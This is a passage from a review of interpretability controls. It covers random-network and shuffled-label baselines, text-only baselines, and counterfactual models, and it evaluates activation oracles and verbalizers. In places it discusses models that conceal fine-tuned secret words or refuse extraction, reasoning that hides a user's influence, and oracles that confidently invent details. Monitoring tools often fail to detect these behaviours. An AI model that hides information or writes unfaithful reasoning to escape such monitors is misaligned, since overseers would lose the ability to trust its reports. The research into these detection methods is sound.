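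Explainer models learn from descriptions like these, so it matters whether a description can score well when the network it describes is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some trained and some randomised in various ways. In many settings, interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar for the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised networks and measuring how abstract the features are. Abstractness matters because even an untrained network can have directions that are active on a single word, and such directions are easy to describe.

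In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained target model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first checked whether good reconstruction means an autoencoder has found the right directions. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequently active. The fourth recovered 43%.

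Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. One had a frozen decoder, which fixed the directions at random values. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights determined which texts activated each direction. In the third, called "soft-frozen", directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for one autoencoder design, trained on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best direction for each concept, and chance is 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing the strengths of directions can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

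| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some directions in the restricted versions received descriptions as specific as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

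Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but their statistics support a somewhat weaker claim. Across their models and layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing, with only three training runs per version.

The version that scores best on editing is also the least random. The researchers calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below 10<sup>−315</sup>. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to 0.55.

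The probing result is more damaging, because random directions scored 0.69, almost as high as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. So if a researcher searches a trained autoencoder for a "being tested" direction and finds one that separates exam questions from chat messages, they should run the same search on random directions.

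Whether a result should survive this kind of control depends on the claim. Chen and colleagues still detected the effect of fine-tuning after replacing the learned directions with random ones. This supported their claim because it was about a change in the model, not about the directions. Random directions can also preserve most of the signal. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses each activation into 64 random combinations of its original numbers and trains a probe on those. The paper treats the result as a measure of how much information survives compression, not as a chance baseline.

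### Choosing what to shuffle

Shuffling all the labels is the easiest control to run, and its result is usually predictable. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes to tell whether the documents given to a model contained enough information to answer a question, too little, or contradictory information. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across 16 models. With randomised labels, it averaged 33.2%, almost exactly chance for three equally common classes.

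A probe trained on shuffled labels will almost always score near chance, because the labels bear no relation to the examples. An exception usually indicates a fault in the procedure. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. They are scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on the real labels scored between 0.71 and 0.77. Those trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer in one setting reached 0.622. Researchers who report the best layer for the real labels should therefore compare it with the best layer for the shuffled ones.

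Shuffled labels can also stay partly predictable because the shuffle preserves some of their structure. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted lists of properties for everyday concepts from BERT's word vectors. On one dataset the score was 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random numbers. The shuffled lists were as sparse as the real ones, and that sparsity alone made them easier to predict. In a more targeted test, Abdelhalim and colleagues gave concepts the wrong category and left their other properties unchanged. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so it depended very little on whether the categories were right.

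Researchers can shuffle the output of a tool that produces words. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decodes tokens from the activations of Kimi K2, a large open model, while Kimi K2 processes meaningless filler, then has a second language model infer the answer from the decoded list. On one task, the second model was right up to 92.4% of the time. When it received the list from a different example, its accuracy fell to 0.6%. It could not have been producing the answers from its training alone, because its training was the same with either list.

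A more demanding kind of shuffle preserves a suspected shortcut and destroys everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) needed this control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They let a model reason in writing, copied an activation from that reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether the answer was right. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. But activations from early in the reasoning gave the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a token's position.

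Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls. In the first, they gave every position a fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang had done with words. Probes averaged 0.615 on these labels, which shows that they could detect position to some extent. The selectivity was 0.221. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions were labeled as successes. Probes averaged 0.552, for a selectivity of 0.284.

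The second control is stricter than a full shuffle, which would have put the baseline at about 0.5. On a multi-step arithmetic task, the probe scored 0.879 and its within-position control about 0.70, so position could account for roughly half of the probe's advantage over guessing. The control does not rule out other shortcuts, such as recognising easy questions, because shuffling between questions also breaks the link between a question's difficulty and its labels.

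Other researchers have adapted the shuffle to different shortcuts:

- *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks that must keep track of a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves both their order and how common each label is at each position. Control probes did no better than a guess from position alone, while real probes were nearly perfect on most tasks.
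- *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a model's token vectors for categories of meaning, such as those in the lexical database WordNet. It shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. If a probe recognised a category because its words are short and common, it would score just as well after the shuffle.
- *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) probes models of electrical activity in the brain and shuffles labels within each patient, so that differences between patients remain. In one dataset the score fell from 0.793 to 0.502, and none of 100 shuffles matched the original.

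### Surface cues pass the shuffle

Shuffled labels and control tasks are best at exposing one of the four routes to a false confirmation, which is a tool that could have fitted any answers. They show that a result depends on the real labels, and a comparison with untrained networks can show that it depends on training. Neither kind of control identifies the property that the probe has detected.

Suppose a probe separates exam questions from chat messages by detecting lettered answer options. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the answer options, so accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Accuracy would fall just as far if the probe detected a representation of being tested, because shuffling would break that link too. The probe is about equally likely to pass the control in both cases, so passing doesn't help distinguish them. The same would happen with a probe for lies if the lies in its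 training data were worded differently from the truths.

If a model does better on short questions, a probe that detects question length would predict correctness, and it would also fall to chance when the labels are shuffled. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* overlooks this when it concludes from its shuffled labels that the probe is "reading the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states". The EEG paper acknowledges that its shuffles do not show "freedom from other confounding".

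Shuffling labels within groups helps control for any cue the researcher can name, provided the cue doesn't perfectly predict the label. To control for answer options, a researcher would shuffle labels separately among prompts with options and prompts without. But if every exam question has options and no chat message does, all the labels in each group are the same and the shuffle changes nothing. The control then scores as high as the real probe, so selectivity is zero. This is the right result, because such data can't be used to tell whether the probe detects answer options or the property the labels are meant to mark. But only a researcher who already suspects the answer options would group prompts this way and see it.

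An untrained network can expose some cues that nobody has thought of. Information about lettered options probably survives random layers, so a probe for "being tested" might do almost as well on an untrained model, which would be a clear warning. A subtler cue, such as the neutral tone of exam questions, may be much easier to extract after training. A probe that relies on tone could then score higher on the trained model than on any random network without detecting testing at all. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* therefore uses both shuffled labels and a classifier given only short strings of characters from the text, which measures how well the wording alone predicts the label.

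## Controls that withhold the activations

A researcher can also keep the labels unchanged and withhold the activations. An *input-only baseline* is a classifier or language model that answers from the input text alone. If it does as well as the tool, the tool's score is no evidence that the tool read anything inside the target model. The baseline can expose surface cues that nobody has identified, because it can use anything in the wording that predicts the label.

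### A probe compared with character counts

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* studies whether models represent the factors that people weigh when they blame someone. It uses short stories in which somebody causes harm, with labels for whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. Linear probes predicted these labels from the activations of five models. For intention and duty, accuracy approached 90% in the three larger models, compared with 50% by chance.

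The text control is a classifier that receives only weighted counts of short character strings from the story. Strings that occur in most stories get little weight. The probes beat shuffled labels in all five models, but they beat the text control across most layers in only three, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen3. The wording of the stories may therefore account for much of what the probes found in the two smallest models, which the comparison with shuffled labels did not reveal.

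Character counts are a weak baseline, however, because they don't capture the connection between "she had been warned" and "he knew the risk", which any competent reader of the story can see. A probe that outperforms them has found information that is easier to extract from activations than from spelling, but that information may still be obvious from the text. A stronger baseline is a language model given the text.

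### The same model, given the text

Li and colleagues built that baseline in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. An activation verbalizer that conveys only the contents of the input text is of little use, since the researcher already has the text.

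The experiment used six fact-extraction tasks that earlier work had used to show that verbalizers succeed. In one, the target model reads a text fragment that mentions the iPhone 4s, and the verbalizer has to name the company that developed it. In the others, the verbalizer has to name a country's currency, the country a dish comes from, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position or a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

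Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, using each as both target model and verbalizer. They trained one verbalizer on the LatentQA questions and gave it the activations of every token at one layer. They also ran Patchscopes, which needs no training, on the activation of the last token. For the baseline, they gave the original model the text and the question, with no activations and no further training.

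On Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer and the baseline both averaged 0.64. On Ministral, the baseline averaged 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral, even though its answer to a question counted as correct if a run at any of the model's layers produced the right one. Its results were also unstable, and its Llama average rose to 0.49 when Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the runs in sequence instead of in parallel.

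The averages hide differences between tasks. On Llama, the verbalizer was significantly better than the baseline on both athlete tasks and significantly worse on dishes. The athlete tasks have far more questions than the others, so if every question counted equally, the verbalizer would lead by about 0.71 to 0.66. On Ministral, about three quarters of the baseline's lead comes from constellations, where the baseline scored 0.67 and the verbalizer 0.39.

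The verbalizer's lead on athletes could come from privileged information or simply from its shorter answers. LatentQA training teaches a model to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer. Li and colleagues note that the scoring rule puts wordy models at a disadvantage.

### Recovering the text from the activations

Unlike the baseline, the verbalizer did not have the text, so it must have used the activations to answer. But it may have recovered only the text from them. If it recovers the word "iPhone", it can supply "Apple" from its own knowledge. This is called *text inversion*.

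To test whether this is feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct a text from the activations the text produces at layer 15. They trained it on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text for search research. They then ran this inverter on the activations from the six tasks and gave its reconstructions, with the questions, to an ordinary Llama that was given no activations.

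Reconstructions from the activations of every token were almost perfect, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The table gives accuracy on Llama. The "Recovered text" column shows the ordinary model's accuracy when it answered from the reconstructions.

| Task | Questions | LatentQA verbalizer | Original text | Recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
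| Dish's country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Recovering the text and then answering from it therefore works about as well as verbalizing, except on the athlete tasks.

Inversion is much harder from a single activation. The best inverter, a small model called T5-Base, reached a BLEU score of only 13. It tended to keep a sentence's structure but change its details. For example, it changed a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year. Answers based on these reconstructions averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had many attempts at each question, and it averaged about 0.10 when Li and colleagues restricted it to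 one source layer and one destination layer.

Poor reconstructions slightly complicate the interpretation. An inverter that writes something other than the original text may be drawing on what the target model associated with that text, which would be privileged information. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inverter only to reproduce the text exactly. The concern doesn't apply to the results from all activations, where there was almost no room for added information.

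*Faithful Activation Verbalization* turns the same two steps into a tool. An inverter reconstructs the text from one activation without receiving any question, so a question's wording cannot influence what it extracts. A separate model then receives only the question and the reconstruction, but it can still answer from its own knowledge.

### What a tie means

The six tasks also cannot show that the activations contain nothing beyond the text, even when a baseline matches the verbalizer. Llama was both the target model and the baseline, so it had the same knowledge in both roles. If Llama's activations represent "Apple" when it processes text about the iPhone, a perfect verbalizer would output "Apple" and be right about as often as Llama itself, so it would tie with the baseline. A tie is equally likely whether the verbalizer reads Llama's knowledge or recovers the text, so the benchmark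 cannot reveal privileged information even where it exists.

A better benchmark would use questions that the target model and the verbalizer answer differently when they read the same text. Li and colleagues, who suggest this, reason that if the verbalizer changes its answer when given the target model's activations, it may be reading them faithfully. In their own version, they trained target models on facts about invented people that the verbalizer had never seen.

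Taking the two models from different families is another way to separate their knowledge. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, but its accuracy on the six tasks ranged from 0.00 to 0.20. They say their training may have been inadequate, so the low accuracy does not show that the approach is impossible.

### What activation oracles learn to do

Activation oracles are especially open to the inversion explanation because much of their training consists of predicting text. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples:

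- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the tokens just before or just after the ones whose activations it receives. The texts are web pages and chatbot conversations.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true.
- 64,000 are LatentQA questions about an assistant's instructions.

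In the first group, the tokens to predict never overlap with the tokens whose activations the oracle receives, so it can't simply name those tokens. But attention has already copied information from earlier tokens into the activation, so an oracle that learns to predict the preceding words is learning to recover part of the input. The second group also rewards recovering the input, since someone who had the text could answer nearly all of the questions.

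Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation for two thirds of the examples in the yes-or-no data, partly because the activations of a whole passage make many of the questions solvable by inversion. They also chose main evaluations in which the prompt did not contain the answer, such as a secret word that a model had learned in fine-tuning. Those results are harder to explain by inversion than a correct answer about a film review.

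### Tests that inversion cannot pass

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 conference paper, examined the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models. It first criticizes the oracles' answers, which were often too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details.

The paper then describes three tasks in which the nearby text does not contain the answer, and the oracle performed at or near chance on all of them. In the first, the oracle had to give the result of the target model's arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In the second, a user's stated preference had changed the target model's answer, and the model's written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could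 not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning. In the third, the target model worked on logic puzzles with a key fact missing, and the oracle could not identify what was confusing the model.

Oracles did better at saying why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the reasoning to change the cause, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the text near the activations they had received, which is what inversion would produce.

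The paper also reports a case in which the oracle did not need even the text. Some Chinese models know about politically censored topics but avoid discussing them. An oracle might be able to extract what they withhold, but in practice its answers came mostly from its own knowledge of the topics. A better control here than an input-only baseline is to ask the oracle the same question with no activations, which the paper recommends as a standard check. If the answer stays the same, the activations contributed nothing to it.

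Some results were positive. The oracles could detect that researchers had slightly altered a model's activations before the change was visible in its output, and they showed some ability to choose among several plausible reasons for a change of course.

### Better oracles and AObench

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of these failures came from how the oracles were scored. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a task about detecting deference to a user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct than when "No" was, and its AUROC was 0.83.

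This is good evidence against the claim that the oracle had learned nothing about deference, but it is not yet evidence of privileged information. Reasoning that works backwards from a preferred answer may sound strained even if it never mentions the user, so a language model that read only the reasoning might also score well above 0.5.

The number of activations also mattered. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched Qwen3-8B, which read the full text, and with 50 it scored higher.

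Bauer and colleagues then changed the training in four ways and measured the effect on AObench, a suite of eleven tests they built for oracles. Scores are adjusted for chance, and the original recipe scored 0.244.

The most effective change was replacing the LatentQA questions, which alone raised the score to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the activations often did not contain the answers to those questions, which would teach an oracle to guess. For the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

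The labels are also better because they depend on what the target model went on to write, whereas LatentQA's labels relied on a language model's prediction of how an assistant with certain instructions would behave. But Claude decides which questions are hard to answer from the text, and it could be wrong. Bauer and colleagues advise researchers to check explicitly that a text-only model does poorly on an evaluation task.

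The other changes helped less. Replacing web pages with text that the target model had written raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274. Taking activations from a somewhat later layer added about 0.025, and using five neighbouring layers added about 0.05. Doubling the strength with which the activations enter the oracle had little effect on the overall score, but raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. All four changes together brought the AObench score to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement from a very low starting point.

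Most of AObench measures whether an oracle is useful, and an oracle can become more useful by getting better at inversion. One test addresses inversion more directly by giving the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text and checking whether its answers differ meaningfully. The new oracles improved considerably on this test. An oracle that only identified those tokens would fail, but one that recovered the earlier text would pass, because the activations also contain traces of that text.

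The fairest control would be a model trained the same way as the oracle but given text instead of activations. Qwen3-8B reading the full text had no training on questions of this kind, so the oracle may have outperformed it at 50 activations partly because of the extra training. Bauer and colleagues trained a text model this way once, early in their project, and it performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. They add that the text model shares the target model's weights, so it can compute the same activations. If the result held up, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, but it would be no better for monitoring a model than reading the transcript.

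### Measuring what the activations add

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes a text-only baseline in its evaluation. A language model reads a transcript and estimates the probability that a specific edit to the prompt would have changed the target model's behaviour. One version of this language model has only the transcript, while others can also make up to five calls to an activation-based tool, such as an activation oracle. The correct answers come from making the edits, so they describe the target model's behaviour rather than the content of its input.

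A tie is more informative here than on the six fact-extraction tasks, because a tool that could read how the model would react should do better than the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that several activation-based tools, including NLAs, did no better. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. It is also possible that the information is there but the tools could not extract it.

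The text-only baseline lost in one of their own experiments. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, after removing documents that gave the answer away. The model received either the document or an NLA's descriptions of a few of its own activations on that document. Across 32 ways of wording the question, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions.

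Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen3-8B has latent knowledge of these things that it does not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained the information. The result of a text-only baseline can therefore depend on which model reads the text. Some of the NLA's advantage may also come from its training on descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, another capable model, wrote after reading similar texts. A researcher could test this by training Qwen3-8B to write the same kind of description from the text and comparing it with the NLA.

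An NLA's reconstruction score also needs a text baseline. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version on the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions quoted the source text in unbroken runs averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They then trained a model to rebuild the activation from the last 12 tokens of the text alone. This model's fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. An FVE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Copying the text could therefore account for most of the NLA's score, although other tests showed little sign that copying had made the descriptions less useful.

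The clearest evidence against text inversion comes from keeping the text constant and changing the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to fine-tuned copies of four models. Each copy had learned to hint at one secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without saying it. On prompts that contained none of these words, the NLA named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The three copies of each model had read the same text, so the NLA could not have identified each copy's word by inverting that text.

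## Tests on models with altered knowledge

The three secret-word copies are examples of *counterfactual models*, copies of a target model in which researchers have changed something, such as a fact it has learned. When the model changes but the prompt stays the same, a tool's report should change if the tool reads the model, but not if it relies on the prompt or on its own knowledge.

To test a verbalizer's report of "I am being tested", a researcher could train one copy of a model on documents that attribute a certain kind of puzzle to safety evaluators, and another on documents that attribute the same kind to a children's magazine. Both copies then read the same puzzle of that kind. If training changed what the copies represent and the verbalizer still reports "I am being tested" for both, the report comes from the puzzle or from assumptions built into the verbalizer.

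### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a test of this kind, PersonaQA. They made up 72 people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these texts. In the test, this target model reads only "My name is" and a name. A verbalizer that has never seen the biographies receives the target model's activations and has to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

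The dataset has three versions:

- In the stereotyped version, the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the facts move between people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the invented version, names and facts are both made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

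The table shows how often the LatentQA verbalizer was right. In the last column, the model had learned the shuffled facts, but an answer counts as correct if it matches the stereotype.

| Attribute | Stereotyped | Shuffled | Invented | Shuffled model, stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
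| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

When the target model had learned shuffled facts, such as that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbalizer still usually placed people in the country their names suggest. It probably recovered the name from the activations and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. It named the stereotyped country more often for this model (94%) than for the one that had learned stereotyped facts (72%). The reverse would be expected if the target model's knowledge had helped. On Ministral, accuracy for the country fell from 100% with stereotyped facts to 1% with shuffled ones.

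Patchscopes seemed to do better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board game. But the scoring rule again gave it 32 attempts at each question, and there are few popular sports to guess from. As a check, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without giving it any activations. It scored 0.19 on both attributes, so guessing could account for most of the apparent success.

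The zeros for the invented facts are harder to interpret. The target model had learned those facts reasonably well, completing sentences about the people with accuracy ranging from 50% for board games to 92% for music. But a verbalizer whose training data never included the word "Veloria" might be unable to produce it, even if it could detect that the person came from somewhere unfamiliar. The facts may also have been missing from the activations. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when it is relevant to the text, and a person's favourite sport is not relevant to "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

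In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied which of the two models, the target and the verbalizer, had learned the shuffled facts. They used Patchscopes on the first ten layers and averaged over the six attributes. Accuracy was 1–3% when neither model had learned the facts and 2–3% when only the target model had, but 19–35% when the verbalizer had learned them too.

### A verbalizer that knows more than its target

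The reverse test gives the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacks. Li and colleagues wrote a larger dataset about 200 invented people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They taught the verbalizer the facts about 160 of the people, then trained it on LatentQA. They first tested it on the other 40 people, applying it to a target model that had learned about all 200. They then applied it to an ordinary Llama that had learned none of the facts.

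| Attribute | Target had learned the facts | Target had not |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero on the ordinary Llama, and conclude that this one was reporting its own knowledge. However, a score of 0.27 could come largely from guessing. If a quarter of the people share one value of an attribute, always naming that value scores 0.25. Li and colleagues don't report a score for always choosing the most common value, so it is unclear how far above guessing these results are.

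The verbalizer seems to have guessed many of its answers. Before its LatentQA training, it could name the favourite sport 97% of the time for people it had learned about. If it had been recalling facts about the people in the test, it should have scored well above 0.26 for sport, unless the later training had damaged its memory.

Guessing matters even more for Patchscopes, which averaged 0.35 with the informed target and 0.37 with the uninformed one. Thirty-two independent random guesses among ten values would include the right one about 97% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>32</sup>). Patchscopes' outputs were clearly not independent random guesses, but a score of 0.35 under this rule is not evidence that it read anything.

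Removing the facts from the target model did not lower either method's average score, so these scores provide no evidence that the verbalizers were reading the facts from it. This holds whether the answers came from memory or from guessing.

Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the informed target's activations, and it averaged only 0.25. The facts may therefore have been hard to extract from those activations with any tool. If so, the verbalizer's failure is weaker evidence about verbalizers in general.

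### Why activation oracles did better

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, reporting that activation oracles can recover facts that a model learned through fine-tuning and that appear nowhere in the input. The original PersonaQA data was not public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They trained each oracle on activations from the original model, then applied it without further training to a copy of the model that had learned the facts.

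On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. LatentQA averaged about 3.5% over the six shuffled attributes in Li and colleagues' experiment. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, but 14% and 35% are still much higher than 3.5%, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

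The oracles had more varied training, which helped on the open models. This variety does not explain the result on Claude, where oracles with less varied training did about equally well.

The two studies also taught their target models the facts in different ways. Karvonen and colleagues used conversations in which the user's message was only "Name:" followed by a name, and the reply was a biography or an interview. The test prompt, "My name is" followed by a name, closely resembles that message. A model trained this way may already be preparing to write about the person when it reaches the end of the prompt, which would bring the facts into its activations. Li and colleagues trained their models just to continue the texts, so there is less reason to expect this of them.

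Guessing could account for part of the score as well. Shuffling breaks the link between names and facts, but football is still a more common favourite sport than most. Karvonen and colleagues say that often only three to five of the 100 people share a value, so always guessing one such value would be right 3–5% of the time. Guessing more popular values would score higher, and an oracle trained to answer briefly may be better at guessing them than an untrained model. Running the oracle on the original model with the same names would test for this, because any accuracy there cannot come from the planted facts.

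The best possible score is also unclear. The altered models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where chance is 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. On Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the altered models did, which is some evidence that the oracles extracted information the models had trouble using.

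Their results on secret words are more convincing. They used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B from earlier work, each with a different secret word. They gave every copy the same prompt, which demanded the word, and gave the oracle activations from that prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. An oracle that ignored the activations would give the same answers for every copy, so it could be right at most 5% of the time on average, and neither guessing nor text inversion can explain the 21%.

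### Oracles that learn to leave something out

In those tests, the oracle was trained on a model that had no secret. An auditor might have only the suspect model to train on. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on the suspect model interprets it worse, though an auditor might expect it to do better.

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Cooperative copies gave clues, while strict copies learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. The researchers trained half of the copies only on secret-word data, and half on an equal mix of that data and ordinary conversations. They then followed Karvonen and colleagues' recipe to train oracles on the original model and on the altered copies, changing only the source of the activations. The effect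 was clearest for cooperative copies trained only on secret-word data.

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% is not a good measure of how well the oracle reads a model's secrets, because in some tests the target model had just given a clue, and an oracle could have recovered the clue and worked out the word from it. But all three kinds of oracle had equal access to the clues, so the clues don't explain why the matching oracle did so much worse. Every oracle did worse on strict copies, and the differences between oracles were smaller there.

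A further check used a model trained to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret. When this model gave hints, the oracle trained on the original model assigned "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The leaf-trained oracle assigned 0.011 and 0.239, and the moon-trained oracle 0.069 and 0.143. Each word got its lowest probability from the oracle that had trained with it. Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon-trained oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but their figures show the reverse. All three oracles gave "moon" the higher probability, so the fair comparison is between oracles on the same word.

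Bersia and Gaintseva then tested whether the missing word was present in the oracles' own activations. They used a probe on these activations to identify which of the five words the target model was keeping secret; chance was 20%. When the prompts concerned the secret word, the probe was right 83–100% of the time, and it did about as well on the fine-tuned oracles as on the one trained on the original model. They conclude that the oracle receives the word but does not convert it into an answer.

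The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The examples for each word came from only two altered models, one cooperative and one strict, and both supplied training and test examples. The probe could have learned to recognise those models by some other trace of their fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for similar probes on the target models. They also report that those probes transferred well between cooperative and strict copies, which makes it less likely that the probes relied only on quirks of individual models.

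An experiment on the oracles themselves gives more direct support. Bersia and Gaintseva removed only the changes that fine-tuning had made to layers 18–23 of each oracle. This raised the probability of the secret word in all five oracles, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Since the input was the same, the oracles must have been receiving information that pointed to the word and failing to use it. The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong answer, so an auditor could not have relied on low confidence as a warning.

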